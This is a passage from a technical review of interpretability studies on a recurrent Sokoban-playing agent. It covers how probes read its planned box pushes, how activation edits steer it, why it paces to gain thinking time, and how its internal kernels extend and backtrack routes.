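A channel can have a high AUC and still produce many false alarms when the event is rare. For example, a channel that is active at 90% of the squares where a box will move right and at 10% of all other squares could have an AUC of about 0.96. But if boxes will move right from only 3 squares in 100, only about a fifth of the active squares are correct. The AUC scores therefore show that the channels rank squares well, but not that a route can be read accurately from a single channel.

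The path channels contain more than a copy of the board. When Taufeeque and colleagues predicted each channel's activity from the contents of the corresponding square, the correlation stayed below 20% for every channel. Adding the future moves of the boxes and agent raised it to 66% for the box-movement channels and 51% for the agent-movement channels. But the test included only the contents of a single square, so the surrounding walls might still predict a good part of the activity.

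### Testing the 50-step figure

The 90% measures recall, because it counts only pushes that the agent eventually made. An arrow on a square that no box ever leaves lowers the F1 but not the recall. If recall was about 90% over all distances, an F1 of 86.4% implies a precision of about 83%, so roughly one arrow in six would be false. Nobody has published the precision at 50 steps, where abandoned plans might be more common.

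Walls also make the direction of a push easier to guess. To push a box up, the agent has to stand below it, and the square above has to be free. A wall directly above the box rules out pushing it up, and also down, since the agent would have to stand inside the wall. Any square with a wall on one side has at most two possible directions, so someone who knew that a push was coming would be right half the time by guessing. The position of the nearest free target would often show which of the two is right. The probe has a harder task, because it must also tell the squares where a push will come from the many where none will. Still, a fair test would compare it at each distance with a predictor that sees only the board, and Taufeeque and colleagues report no such comparison.

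The DRC(1,1) result partly fills this gap. Walls restrict that network's pushes just as much, yet its long-range readings were worse, so walls alone probably don't produce the 90%. This isn't conclusive, because a weaker agent may change its plans more often, which would make its distant pushes harder to predict no matter how informative the walls were.

Taufeeque and colleagues left out the first five steps of every episode on the grounds that the plan was still forming, so the figure of 50 steps describes an agent that has already had at least 15 ticks to compute. That is reasonable for finding out what a finished plan looks like, but the first few moves often decide whether a level stays solvable. Another of their measurements suggests that the plan is harder to read in those early steps. On hard levels, the box probe's F1 was 51% at the steps where the agent starts pacing, which are mostly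 among the first five, and 68% at matching steps where the agent wasn't pacing. Both are well below the 86.4% for the rest of the episode.

Leaving out the opening also affects which pushes can be counted. A reading 50 steps ahead, taken after the fifth step, requires a push at about step 55 or later. Only long episodes have a push that late, and by then the agent has often placed most of the boxes. The last box may have only one free target, which would make its pushes easier to predict than average.

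The probe also doesn't recover the order in which the agent will carry out its plan. Taufeeque and colleagues trained separate probes to identify the next box the agent would move and the next target it would fill, with F1 scores of 74.2% and 54.3% respectively. Bush and colleagues had little success reading the action at a given future step, and they point out that a board full of planned paths doesn't reveal which path the agent will follow first.

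A probe can read most pushes correctly and still misread most whole plans. If a plan contains 15 pushes and the probe reads each correctly with probability 0.9, independently of the others, it reads the whole plan correctly only 21% of the time (0.9^15 ≈ 0.21). Reading whole plans correctly 90% of the time would require 99.3% accuracy on each push. Real errors are unlikely to be independent, because if the network has chosen the wrong target for a box, several arrows along the route will be wrong together. For the same error rate per push, clustered errors leave more plans free of errors. The true share of fully correct plans could therefore be well above 21%, but it can't be determined from the published score. Bush and colleagues did see many plans with small flaws, such as one missing arrow in an otherwise complete route, and the network nearly always repaired them later.

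The number of steps is also a poor measure of how long a chain of moves the network had to work out. Suppose a level needs 60 steps, about 15 for each of four boxes, and the last box has to travel six squares. Early in the episode, those six pushes are some 50 steps away, but only because the agent will move the other boxes first. The network can mark the last box's route by linking six squares, without simulating the 50 steps in between, as long as the earlier pushes leave the route open. Bush and colleagues observed the network extending routes for several boxes within the same tick, as we would expect if it plans them in parallel.

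Because the network applies the same weights at every square, it can learn from rewards that arrive within a few steps to represent the last box's route as well as the first's. A push 50 steps away could therefore be readable even if the network learned very little from rewards at that distance, which matters for the comparison with the discount horizon.

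## Does the agent act on the distant part of its plan?

Suppose that at step 5 a probe correctly decodes a push that the agent will make at step 55. The network might never use the representation the probe reads, and instead work out the push afresh from the board at step 55. It might keep the representation but use it only at step 55. Or the representation might already affect the move at step 5, for example by stopping the agent from blocking the route. The probe's reading is the same in all three cases, but the behavioural horizon reaches 50 steps only in the third.

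Researchers rewrite the arrows in the network's activations during play to test whether the arrows drive the agent's moves or are only a by-product.

A trained probe supplies the edit. Because its score for an answer is a weighted sum of the numbers stored at a square, adding the weights for that answer to those numbers raises the score. Bush and colleagues turned an arrow to "up" in this way. Taufeeque and colleagues instead made the smallest change to the activations h that brings the score up to a chosen strength α:

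h′ = h + (p / ‖p‖²) · max(0, α − h·p)

Here p is the list of weights. The researchers also set the scores of the other answers to zero. A weak edit may do nothing, and a very strong one makes the agent move at random, so they searched for the strength that worked best for each probe.

### Steering the agent onto a longer route

Bush and colleagues built two sets of 200 levels, each set made from 25 designs in eight orientations. In the first set, the agent can walk to the boxes by a short or a long route. In the second, three boxes stand next to targets, and the agent can push the fourth to its target by a short or a long route. Without intervention, the agent takes the short route.

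The researchers wrote "never" onto the squares of the short route at every step. They also put one arrow at the start of the long route and kept it there until the agent had followed it. An edit counted as a success only if the agent solved the level by the long route. For comparison, they added random vectors of about the same size at the same squares.

| Edit | Layer 1 | Layer 2 | Layer 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
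| Agent's path, trained probes | 94.6% | 90.1% | 98.8% |
| Agent's path, random vectors | 33.7% | 29.8% | 27.8% |
| Box's route, trained probes | 56.2% | 72.7% | 80.6% |
| Box's route, random vectors | 31.5% | 30.9% | 4.1% |

The random vectors did surprisingly well on the agent's path, but their results varied widely. On layer 3 the five vectors averaged 27.8% with a standard deviation of 38 points, so at least one of them must have worked on more than two thirds of the levels. Some disturbances of the short path can apparently send the agent the other way, regardless of what the probe decodes from them. The box result on layer 3 is clearer, at 80.6% for the probe's vectors against 4.1% for the random ones.

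The layer that probes read most accurately was not always the layer where edits worked best. Probes read box directions best from layer 2, but box edits worked best on layer 3. The difference was clearer in the DRC with nine layers and one tick, where probes were somewhat more accurate at layer 8 than at layer 6, yet box edits succeeded far more often at layer 6. Bush and colleagues suggest that this network alters its box plan only in layer 6. Later layers would then hold a copy that probes can read but that has less influence on the plan.

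### Edits on hard levels

An agent is easy to steer in a handmade level with two workable routes. Taufeeque and colleagues instead tested steering on the hard Boxoban levels, at ordinary moments of play, and counted how often the agent's action changed to match the edit.

| Probe used for the edit | Average effect | Best-case effect |
|---|---|---|
| Box directions | 49.3% | 82.5% |
| Agent directions | 7.1% | 20.7% |
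| Next box to move | 5.5% | 15.1% |
| Next target to fill | 4.6% | 13.2% |

The average includes every alternative direction, even bad ones. The researchers noticed that box edits tended to fail when the new push would have led to an obvious dead end, such as a box stuck against a wall when its target was elsewhere. They therefore added the best-case figure, which counts a position as a success if at least one of the three alternative directions worked without causing such a dead end.

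That rule gives each position three tries. If the tries were independent, a 49.3% success rate per try would produce at least one success 87% of the time, and a 7.1% rate would do so 20% of the time. Both results are close to the published best-case figures, so the extra tries alone could explain the increase. The best-case figure is therefore weak evidence that the network was rejecting bad pushes, though it is fair evidence that one can usually redirect a box somehow.

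Differences between the two tests may explain why the scores for agent directions were so much lower than the 98.8% that Bush and colleagues achieved. In their handmade levels, the agent had a long walk, the other path also led to the boxes, and the edits covered several squares. On the hard levels, the edit changed a single square, and the new direction often led nowhere useful. Many of those edits also came while the agent was pushing a box, when the box arrows seem to take priority. The two groups also used different networks and slightly different labels.

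### Editing and erasing the path channels

In later work, Taufeeque and colleagues edited the path channels directly, without a probe. Over 10,000 moves, they could make the agent take some alternative action 88.1% of the time by changing the box-movement and agent-movement channels together, 86.3% by changing only the box channels, and 53.2% by changing only the agent channels. Because a success with any alternative action counted, these rates should be compared with the earlier probes' best-case rates of 82.5% for boxes and 20.7% for the agent, not with their averages. The improvement is small for boxes but large for the agent's own movements. The large improvement supports the researchers' view that the earlier probes mixed in channels with no influence on behaviour.

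They also tested whether the network needs the memory in these channels. At each step they set the chosen channels' previous values to zero and recomputed them from the previous view of the board. This kept whatever the network could work out again at once, but erased anything the channels had carried over from earlier moves. On medium levels, erasing the memory of the 59 path channels cut the solve rate by 57.6%, while erasing that of the other 37 channels cut it by 10.5%. Group size explains only part of the gap, because erasing the memory of a random 37 of the path channels still cut the solve rate by 41.3%.

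So the network relies on its stored plan and can't simply rebuild it from the board at every move. Some of the performance loss may come from putting the network in a state that never occurred in training, although the method was meant to limit that. But the erased memory included pushes due in two steps as well as in forty. Erasing only the long-term channels would begin to separate their effects, but the study doesn't report that test.

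### What the edits show about distance

On the hard levels, Taufeeque and colleagues edited only the square where the relevant box, target or agent was at that moment. The path-channel edits likewise aimed to change the next action. These tests show that the plan drives the agent's next move. They don't show whether distant parts of the plan affect that move, because the scores could be the same even if the arrow for step 50 had no effect until step 49.

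The network's wiring suggests that distant arrows have little direct effect on the agent's current move. The agent-movement channels copy the box routes, shifted by one square to where the agent has to stand. Another four channels, one per direction, pick out the move at the agent's current square. Four more spread that move across the whole board, where the read-out network reads it. Editing this last group set the agent's action 99.7% of the time, so a distant arrow has to change what reaches these channels to change the current move. One long-term channel, for walking right, also appears to subtract far-off moves from the channel that picks out the next step to the right.

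The network also often replans. In one nearly empty level, Taufeeque and colleagues edited the network to set a box's direction for four steps, and the agent followed. When they stopped, it found a shorter route and switched to it. They report that the agent usually replans when an edit imposes a poor plan. But an edit can last when the alternatives are equally good. In a level with two equal paths, the unedited agent took three steps to the right, walked back and went left. When the researchers wrote one of the paths into the network on the first step only, the agent followed it all the way.

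Four results come closer to the question of distance.

In the handmade levels of Bush and colleagues, the network filled in the rest of the long route from one arrow at its start, and the agent followed that route until it had solved the level. The edit therefore changed a plan as well as a single move. But the researchers kept writing "never" on the short route throughout the episode, so the agent had little chance to switch to it. Leaving out these "never" edits lowered the success rate, much more for the agent's path than for the box's route, but because they covered near and far squares together, the result doesn't show which squares mattered.

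Taufeeque and colleagues traced how a later push, stored in a long-term channel, becomes the current plan after another box has crossed the same square. Suppose the first box will leave the square to the right and the second will leave it downwards. The long-term "down" channel constantly sends a signal to the short-term "down" channel, where it is multiplied by a second quantity. The short-term "right" channel holds that quantity close to zero. Once the agent has pushed the first box right, the new view of the board clears the short-term "right" channel at that square. The second quantity then rises, the signal gets through, and "down" becomes the short-term plan for the square.

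The best evidence that the network stores distant pushes for later use comes from averaging the signals that flow between channels. It also suggests that storing these pushes keeps them from interfering in the meantime, since directions at a square compete only among the short-term channels. However, the researchers didn't rewrite the long-term arrow and check whether the later push changed.

**Changing a later move to prevent an earlier mistake.** Bush and colleagues also built 200 corridor levels in which a greedy push at the entrance cuts off a second box. Without extra thinking time, the agent failed all of them. In one version of the experiment, they left the near box's arrow alone and edited only the entrance square, adding an arrow for the agent's later step through it. On layer 2, this was highly effective at making the agent push the near box aside, whereas editing the box's own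 arrow did no better than a random vector. An arrow for a later move therefore changed an earlier push, but the later move was only one step away, because the agent stands right in front of the entrance after pushing the box aside.

The experiment does suggest how more distant parts of the plan could affect what the agent does now. When the agent has time to think, the planned path grows back to the entrance without any edit. Distant arrows could therefore act indirectly, each helping to create the next until the chain reaches a square that affects the agent's current move.

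Taufeeque and colleagues wrote two unfinished routes for the same box into the network's starting state, one 13 squares long and the other 7. When each route lacked its last two squares, the network completed both and chose the longer one. When the longer route lacked three squares, the network chose the shorter one. Removing a single arrow, about ten pushes along the longer route, therefore changed the network's choice. This is the most distant edit with a reported effect on an earlier choice. The result comes from one handmade level and an artificial starting state, and ten pushes is far short of 50 steps. Related edits at walls, made to study backtracking, also show that an arrow can affect its neighbours in the long-term channels, but those tests measured changes in the plan, not in the agent's next move.

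### The missing test

Neither group has edited a single arrow k steps ahead and measured how the agent's current move changes as k grows. To do this, one would let the agent play a level and record when it makes each push, then return to an early position and rewrite only the arrow for the push k steps later. The experiment should measure the change in the probability of each possible move, because a distant arrow might shift the odds without changing the agent's choice. Repeating the edit with a random vector of the same size at the same square would show how much of the effect comes from disturbance alone.

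In most positions, the best next move is the same wherever the last box ends up, so we would learn little from failing to change it. The corridor levels are better because a distant push determines whether the tempting move is a mistake. The test should also vary distance in steps and distance in squares separately, since a push many steps away may be only a few squares away. If we increased k only by lengthening the corridor, the effect could weaken just because the signal had further to travel across the board.

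Finally, the network would need time to respond. If distant arrows work by relay, an edit may have no effect in the three ticks before the next move but a large one after a few thinking steps. The edit would have to stay in place during those steps, or the network might repair it before it affects the move. If the effect still vanished beyond k = 15 on levels where the distant push should decide the present move, the agent's behavioural horizon on those levels would be about 15 steps, even if a probe could read its pushes 50 steps ahead.

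## What does the agent's pausing reveal about how far it looks ahead?

Without an experiment that edits distant arrows one at a time, the best evidence about the behavioural horizon comes from giving the agent more time to think. A thinking step adds three ticks of computation and leaves the board, the network's weights and the discount factor unchanged. If a few thinking steps let the agent avoid a mistake it otherwise makes, the mistake came from too little computation, not from a fixed preference for early rewards.

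### Forced thinking time

Guez and colleagues made the agent do nothing for up to ten steps at the start of each level, and tested five trained networks on the same 5,000 medium levels. With this extra time, the DRC networks solved about 5% more levels. A plain LSTM, whose memory is a single list of numbers rather than a grid, didn't improve, so whether extra time helps depends on the network.

In *Planning behavior in a recurrent neural network that plays Sokoban*, Garriga-Alonso, Taufeeque and Gleave (2024) repeated the test on 50,000 medium levels. (This is the first version of the paper; a later one reported the 50-step probe measurement.) They gave the network up to 16 "thinking steps", showing it the opening view of the board once more for each step before letting it move. DRC(3,3) solved 76.6% of the levels with no thinking steps and 81.3% with six. *Pacing Outside the Box* (Taufeeque,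 Quirke and colleagues, 2024), a summary for general readers, reports that the success rate levelled off or fell slightly after six steps. Much longer pauses can hurt performance, as on one human-made level that the network solved with up to 16 thinking steps but failed with 32 or more.

The gain of 4.7 points is the net result of larger changes in both directions:

| Effect of six thinking steps | Share of medium levels |
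|---|---|
| Solved only with thinking | 6.9% |
| Solved only without thinking | 2.2% |
| Solved both ways, higher return with thinking | 19.0% |
| Solved both ways, same return | 50.2% |
| Solved both ways, lower return with thinking | 5.3% |
| Unsolved both ways | 16.5% |

With extra steps to think, the agent solved 29% of the levels it would otherwise have failed, and failed 3% of those it would otherwise have solved. If the extra steps had only disturbed its play, it would have gained and lost about equally many levels. It gained three times as many levels as it lost, so thinking helps, though a few of the gains were probably luck.

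To find out what kind of level benefits from more thinking, the researchers computed the shortest solution to each level with A*, a standard search algorithm. They grouped the levels by the fewest thinking steps the network needed to solve them. Levels that needed more thinking steps had longer optimal solutions on average. The number of positions A* examined, another measure of difficulty, was only weakly related to the number of thinking steps needed.

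This trend seems to arise because DRC(3,3) can use extra thinking steps to work out longer solutions, though part of it could come from how the levels were grouped. A network that solves a level only occasionally will tend to fail at several settings before it succeeds at one, and long levels are more likely to be solved only occasionally. But this should also produce the trend in the smaller DRC(1,1), and the levels it solved with more thinking steps were no longer than those it solved with fewer. DRC(1,1) seems to use extra thinking steps mostly to repair plans of a length it could already handle.

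The length of a solution is an upper limit on how far ahead the agent needed to look, but we can't infer from it how far the agent did look. For example, solving a 60-step level may depend on avoiding a single mistake whose effect shows up after ten steps.

Another of the team's comparisons suggests that thinking time gives no special advantage on hard levels. They plotted success on harder levels against success on unfiltered levels at many points in training. The ResNet has no memory, so it can't benefit from seeing the same board again, yet its results fell on the same curve as those of DRC(3,3). When the two were equally good at unfiltered levels, they were about equally good at the harder ones. DRC(3,3) got further along the curve and ended up solving 42.8% of the hard levels, against 26.2% for the ResNet. Carrying computation from one step to the next makes the agent better overall,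 but it doesn't clearly help more on the levels that demand the most foresight.

The benefit also depends on the network's architecture. Bush and colleagues trained a DRC with one layer and nine ticks per move, and five thinking steps let it solve only 0.8% more medium levels. It had trained for just 100 million steps, so it may not have learned to use the extra time well.

### Greedy by default

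In one medium level that Garriga-Alonso and colleagues describe, the agent without thinking steps first pushes a box one square to the right. It then goes back to place a second box, but by then it can't get a third box to its target. It places the boxes it can and stays mostly still until time runs out. After six thinking steps, the agent places the second box first and solves the level.

To see whether this was typical, the researchers recorded when the agent placed each box. Over all medium levels, thinking time made it place every box sooner. But on the levels that the agent failed without thinking time but solved with six thinking steps, thinking made it place its first three boxes later, the first by about four steps. DRC(1,1) also placed its first three boxes later when it had time to think.

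On the same levels, the thinking agent placed the fourth box sooner. This result is harder to interpret than the averages for the first three boxes. An agent that fails a level never has all four boxes on targets at once, so it has a time for the fourth box only if it pushed another box off a target along the way.

The timings show that the unaided agent takes points too quickly, but they don't show how far ahead the neglected consequence was. The corridor levels are more informative because longer corridors required more thinking steps. Bush and colleagues found that thinking time let the agent solve the large majority of the 200 corridor levels that it otherwise always failed. With the same weights, the agent therefore has a longer behavioural horizon when the network has had more ticks.

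The discount doesn't make these greedy pushes worthwhile. Even the longest corridor takes 14 steps to walk each way, so the agent could normally finish well before the break-even point of about 76 steps. And if the discount did make them worthwhile, a few thinking steps would not change the agent's choice.

The discount may still contribute indirectly. When an agent will probably fail anyway, it has reason to take the nearest point, and an agent with an unfinished plan is more likely to fail. Garriga-Alonso and colleagues similarly suggest that, because each step reduces the reward, an agent that acts at once and sometimes ruins a level could earn more on average than one that always pauses to plan.

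### Walking in circles

The agent sometimes takes extra time without being made to. In another medium level, it walks down, up, down, up and down again before it touches a box, and then solves the level. When given six thinking steps at the start, it goes straight to the first box and plays the same solution.

Garriga-Alonso and colleagues call a sequence of steps a cycle if it returns the agent and every box to where they were earlier in the game. Each step in a cycle loses the agent 0.1 points and delays every later reward, but it also gives the network three more ticks. The researchers ran DRC(3,3) on the medium levels and found 13,702 cycles, leaving out those that only revisited the positions of another cycle. Most began within the first five steps, when the network has had the least time to form a plan.

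Two experiments tested whether the agent uses cycles to gain computation. In one, the researchers gave the agent six thinking steps at the start of each level, and about 75% of the cycles in the first five steps disappeared.

In the other, they replaced each cycle of N steps, wherever it occurred in a level, with N thinking steps, during which the agent stands still. If the agent needs only the extra time and not the movement, it should carry on afterwards as though it had walked the cycle, and it usually did. In at least 60% of cases, it then passed through the same positions for at least 30 steps, which is the median length of a whole solution on the unfiltered training levels. In 82% of cases, it began no new cycle during the next N steps.

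Probes of the network show that the stored plan is worse than usual when a cycle begins. The box-probe F1 is 17 points lower than at comparable steps without a cycle. The plan also improves faster during cycles. On medium levels, F1 rose by an average of 1.40 percentage points per step in cycles and 0.84 outside them.

In this comparison, the researchers matched the two groups by how far into the level the steps came, but not by how good the plan already was. A poor plan has more room to improve, so it might have improved quickly whatever the agent did. The agent also pushes boxes outside cycles, so the network has to keep its plan in line with a changing board. The difference in speed is modest. Over six steps, a plan would gain about 8 points in a cycle and 5 outside one, a difference much smaller than the 17-point gap at the start.

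### Are the cycles deliberate?

The agent may walk in circles in order to think, as the word "pacing" suggests, or it may start walking before its plan has settled, change the plan on the way, and turn back. Its false start in the handmade level with two equal paths looks like an example of the second. Thinking steps would remove those cycles too, because the plan could settle before the first move. In either case, the network also gains computation during the cycle. So the two replacement experiments are good evidence that extra computation makes the cycles unnecessary, but they can't show that training taught the agent to walk in circles in order to think.

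Some cycles may be accidental. When Garriga-Alonso and colleagues repeated the first experiment with DRC(1,1), about 60% of the early cycles disappeared, compared with 75% for DRC(3,3). They suggest that the weaker network walks in circles by accident more often. The remaining 25% doesn't measure how many of DRC(3,3)'s cycles were accidental, because six thinking steps may have been too few for some levels, and some of the cycles that disappeared may have been changes of plan.

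The researchers also trained a probe to detect whether the agent was in a cycle. Its F1 was only 31%, compared with 13% for always predicting a cycle. This suggests that the network has no clear internal signal that the agent is pausing. But the probes' training data left out the first five steps of each level, where most cycles begin, so this probe probably missed the most important cases. A network could also learn to pace without such a signal if weak, incomplete plans produced moves that cancel out.

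The strongest reason to think that training at least doesn't select against these cycles is that they persist. Every wasted step lowers the return, and the algorithm has two billion training steps in which to remove a useless habit. But the agent doesn't always pause when it should. The agent that Bush and colleagues trained could choose not to move, and the penalty for each step was only 0.01 points. On the 200 corridor levels it still made the fatal push, although waiting a few steps would usually have saved the level. To pause at the right moment, the network has to detect that its plan is unreliable, and in a corridor the first signs of a problem may reach the entrance only after the agent has moved.

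The 4.7-point gain from forced thinking probably understates the full value of thinking, because the agent already gives itself extra time by pacing. The 76.6% success rate without thinking steps includes levels on which it paced before committing itself. Pacing also helps explain why thinking time raised the return on about a quarter of the levels that the agent solved either way, since an agent that has already thought can skip the pacing.

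### How the benefit changes during training

The ability to use extra time appears early in training. After about 70 million training steps, less than 4% of the total, the DRC(3,3) that Garriga-Alonso and colleagues trained already benefited strongly from thinking steps.

Bush and colleagues saved a copy of their agent every million training steps for the first 50 million. For each copy, they trained new probes and counted how many more of 1,000 medium levels it solved with five thinking steps than with none. The copies that benefited reliably from thinking were those whose plans the probes could read well. Copies that used the extra ticks to improve their stored plans also tended to solve more levels. Many abilities improve together early in training, so these correlations are only supporting evidence, but they fit the experiments in which editing the plan changed the agent's behaviour.

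After the early rise, the benefit of forced thinking kept growing on hard levels but slowly shrank on medium ones. Garriga-Alonso and colleagues suggest that fewer medium levels require extra thought as the network's rules of thumb improve. They add that the agent may also get better at pacing when a level does require extra thought, so forced thinking adds less.

Part of the decline may have a simpler explanation. The agent failed 52% of the medium levels after 100 million training steps and 23% after two billion, so there were fewer failed levels that thinking time could help it solve. It still failed more than half of the hard levels, which left plenty of room for the benefit to grow. The share of failed levels that the agent solves when given time to think would be a better measure than the number of percentage points gained. If that share stayed constant, the gain in percentage points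 on medium levels would shrink even if the network used its time exactly as before.

### The price of a pause

The rewards and the discount factor determine how useful a pause must be before it raises the return. The calculation below, which is this reference's own, assumes a 30-step solution, a penalty of 0.1 per step, and a failed level that runs to step 120. It ignores the points for individual boxes.

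Seen from the start of the level, solving it in T steps is better than failing it by

D(T) = 10γ^T + 0.1 × (γ^T + γ^(T+1) + … + γ^119)

The first term is the finishing reward. The second is the step penalties that the agent avoids by finishing before the time limit. At γ = 0.97, D(30) is 5.26 points. Six idle steps turn the 30-step solution into a 36-step one, and D(36) is 4.37 points. The return from failing is the same with or without the pause, because the level runs to step 120 either way. If the agent solves the level with probability p when it acts at once and p′ when it pauses, the pause pays only if

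p′ / p > D(30) / D(36) = 1.20

So six idle steps have to raise the chance of solving by about 20% in relative terms, for example from 50% to 60%. Without discounting, a rise of about 3% would be enough.

| γ | One idle step | Three idle steps | Six idle steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.95 | 5% | 17% | 36% |
| 0.97 | 3% | 10% | 20% |
| 0.99 | 1% | 4% | 8% |
| 1 (no discounting) | 0.5% | 2% | 3% |

*Relative rise in the chance of solving that makes a pause worthwhile*

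The discount accounts for almost all of the required rise at γ = 0.97. With a step penalty of 0.01, as in the agent that Bush and colleagues trained, the required rise for a six-step pause is still 20%. The penalty has little effect because a failing agent incurs it until step 120 whether or not it pauses. The length of the solution also has little effect, and a 50-step solution gives a required rise of 21%. Counting the points for boxes would increase the required rise somewhat, since even a failing agent usually places a few boxes and a pause delays those points.

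By this measure, the agent shouldn't pause on every medium level. Six forced thinking steps raised its success rate from 76.6% to 81.3%, a relative rise of 6%. The researchers did not count those steps against the agent. If they had, the rise would have fallen well short of the required 20%, though it would have been enough without discounting. A six-step pause on every medium level would be worthwhile only if γ were above roughly 0.993. The comparison is rough because it leaves out the steps that thinking saves on levels the agent would have solved anyway.

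Pausing makes even less sense on most of the levels the agent trained on. It ended up solving 99.3% of unfiltered test levels, so its success rate could rise by less than 1% in relative terms. Even one idle step on every level would need a 3% rise to be worthwhile. But a pause on a difficult level can easily be worthwhile. If an agent solves a certain type of level half the time, and six idle steps raise that to three quarters, the relative rise is 50%. If it already solves more than 83% of them, six idle steps can't be worthwhile even if they make success certain. Training should therefore favour an agent that pauses when its plan is poor and otherwise acts at once. The low probe scores at the start of cycles fit this, but the corridor levels show that the agent is far from perfect at choosing when to pause.

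Retraining the network with a "do nothing" action that carries a smaller penalty than a move could help separate deliberate pauses from changes of mind, because an agent that turns back only when its plan changes has no use for such an action. It would also reduce the penalty for pausing. Suppose an idle step loses 0.05 points and a move still loses 0.1. For levels that the agent solves 76.6% of the time, the rise in solve rate needed to justify a six-step pause falls from about 16 percentage points to about 9. However, the agent would also have a reason to idle after making a level unsolvable, since waiting for the time limit would lose fewer points than walking around. Idle steps at the start of levels that the agent goes on to solve would therefore be better evidence of thinking than the total number of idle steps.

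The calculation also predicts that agents trained at a higher γ should pause more. At γ = 0.99, a relative rise of only 8% would justify six idle steps, so pausing would be worthwhile on many more levels. The discount can therefore affect how far the agent looks ahead in two ways: a higher γ gives distant rewards more weight, and it reduces the reward lost to discounting while the agent pauses to compute. Since extra ticks let the plan grow further along a corridor, an agent that paused more often could act on more distant consequences even with the same rule for extending plans.

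One could test this by training the same network at several discount factors and counting the cycles in the first five steps. The levels should be equally difficult for all the agents, because an agent that forms good plans immediately has less reason to pause. Every agent should also get the same number of forced thinking steps. If a higher γ lengthened the behavioural horizon only by encouraging pauses, this should remove most of the difference in horizon between the agents.

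## What limits the length of the plan inside the network?

Pausing helps the agent because its planned routes grow during the extra ticks. But on a board much larger than the ones it trained on, the agent can fail a simple level however long it thinks, because the route inside the network stops growing before it is complete. In *Interpreting learned search*, an earlier version of *Path Channels and Plan Extension Kernels*, Taufeeque, Tucker and colleagues (2025) traced how the weights of DRC(3,3) build a route.

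### How a route grows

Each layer updates a square by applying sets of learned weights, called kernels, to the 3×3 patch around it. An arrow can therefore affect only the squares next to it each time a layer runs.

When the network processes the board, it starts routes at both ends by activating path channels on a few squares leading away from each box and a few leading into each target. For example, if there is free floor to the left of a target, the network marks some of those squares "right", because a box coming from there would be moving right. Bush and colleagues found that their network planned routes for boxes even on boards with no agent.

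Plan extension kernels then lengthen these pieces square by square. If the box-right channel is active at one square, a kernel activates the same channel at the next square to the right, which extends a route forwards from a box. Another kernel does the same to the left, which extends a route backwards from a target. A second type of kernel turns the route by activating a different channel, such as box-down. These kernels have smaller weights, so a route normally turns only where it can't continue straight.

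On their own, the kernels would extend a route past the target or into a wall. Other weights prevent this by adding negative values to the path channels at targets, at walls and next to boxes.

Two directions can also compete for the same square. The short-term channels for different directions have negative weights between them, so the strongest channel lowers the activations of the others until only one stays active.

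In one small handmade level, a box can reach its target by going down and then right, or by going right and then down. Both routes are equally good. The network runs three ticks before each move, and its box channels develop as follows:

| Tick | State of the two routes |
|---|---|
| 2 (before the first move) | Parts of both routes are visible. "Down" and "right" are about equally strong at the box's square. |
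| 3 to 5 | Straight kernels lengthen the pieces from both ends, and turn kernels add the corners. |
| 6 (before the second move) | "Down" wins at the box's square. The weights from the "down" channel to itself are slightly larger, which breaks the tie. |
| 8 (before the third move) | The routes stop growing. The route that starts with "right" is dying out. |

When the researchers set the weights between the box-down and box-right channels to zero, both routes stayed active. So in this level, the suppression between these channels removes the second route.

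### Backing out of a dead end

A route that runs into a wall has to disappear before a better one can replace it. Taufeeque and colleagues show this on a 20×20 level. A route growing backwards from the target reaches a junction, where it could continue straight up or turn left. The straight kernel is stronger, so the route goes up, turns at a wall and runs into another wall.

The wall square takes a strongly negative value. The extension kernels spread negative values the same way as positive ones, so the negative value travels back along the failed branch and erases it. At the junction, the arrow for the failed branch weakens and stops suppressing the alternative. The route then grows in the other direction until it meets the part growing from the box. *Reverse-engineering a neural network that plans*, a set of conference slides by Taufeeque, Tucker and colleagues, shows the collision at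 tick 17 and the correct route at tick 29, four moves later. A dead end therefore uses up time both while the branch grows and while the negative value travels back.

To test this explanation, the researchers forced the values at the wall squares to be positive. The network then failed to backtrack and planned a route straight through the wall. The researchers also searched 512 levels for moments when a planned square lost more than half its activation in one step and had a neighbour with a negative value. Making the neighbour's value positive prevented the loss in 85% of cases for long-term channels and 49% for short-term ones. They suggest that the short-term figure is lower because negative values in those channels also come from competition between directions and from rules for avoiding deadlocks.

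The test probably overstates the effect somewhat. Changing a negative value to a positive one removes the signal to backtrack, but it also adds a positive signal, which the extension kernels would pass to the neighbouring square anyway. Setting the value to zero would remove the backtracking signal without adding a positive one.

### How fast a route can grow

DRC(3,3) runs its three layers once per tick, with three ticks per move, so an arrow's influence can spread at most nine squares per move through the kernels. Routes grow more slowly in practice. On the 20×20 level, the paper reports that they extended 7 to 10 squares from the box and the target "within the first four steps". The figure it cites shows the fourth tick, so "steps" probably means ticks, which would make the rate about two squares per tick, including the squares marked when the network first processed the board. In the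 corridor levels of Bush and colleagues, each thinking step let the agent handle about four more squares, or about 1.3 per tick.

Taufeeque and colleagues think this need for speed partly explains why the network has several path channels for each direction. Having copies in different layers allows a route to advance more than once within a tick.

A network with fewer layers may build its plan more slowly, but it can make up for this by continuing the plan over several moves. Anokhin and colleagues compared recurrent Sokoban networks with two and four layers, each of which ran once per move. They used probes to read the agent's future movements, and set the probes so that about 93% of the predicted movements were correct. At the start of an episode, the probes found more of the upcoming movements in the four-layer network. The two-layer network caught up within a few moves, and the two performed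 almost equally well. The probe scores combine near and distant movements, so they don't measure how far ahead the plans reached, but they suggest that the amount of computation per move affects how soon a plan is ready more than how good it eventually becomes.

### Why a route stops growing

On larger boards, more thinking steps can't extend a route indefinitely, because the activation in the path channels weakens as the route gets longer. On a 40×40 version of the backtracking level, Taufeeque and colleagues found that the network couldn't extend its plan beyond 10 to 15 squares. They also noticed that routes tend to grow towards a matching box or target only if the two are at most 10 to 15 squares apart.

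The researchers attribute this to training only on 10×10 levels, which made the kernels just strong enough for boxes and targets that are fairly close together. The geometry of the game supports this explanation. The playable area is 8×8, and a box that touches the outer wall can never leave it, because the agent can't get behind the box. Without inner walls, the longest direct route is therefore 12 pushes. Inner walls can force a detour, but the network would rarely have needed a route much longer than 15 squares.

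How far a route reaches can depend sharply on the weights. Suppose, as an invented example, that each square passes 80% of its activation to the next, and that an arrow is too weak to use below 10% of the starting strength. The route then reaches 10 squares. With weights 20% larger, each square passes on 96%, and the route reaches 56 squares. With weights 40% larger, each square passes on 112%, so the signal grows along the route. The real network has gates that keep activations from growing without limit, but it responds to such changes in a broadly similar way.

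Taufeeque and colleagues multiplied the recurrent kernels, which update and maintain the hidden state, by 1.2. They then ran the network on two types of level that they could enlarge. In the zig-zag levels, the path to the target runs back and forth through long alleys.

| Type of level | Original network | Recurrent kernels multiplied by 1.2 |
|---|---|---|
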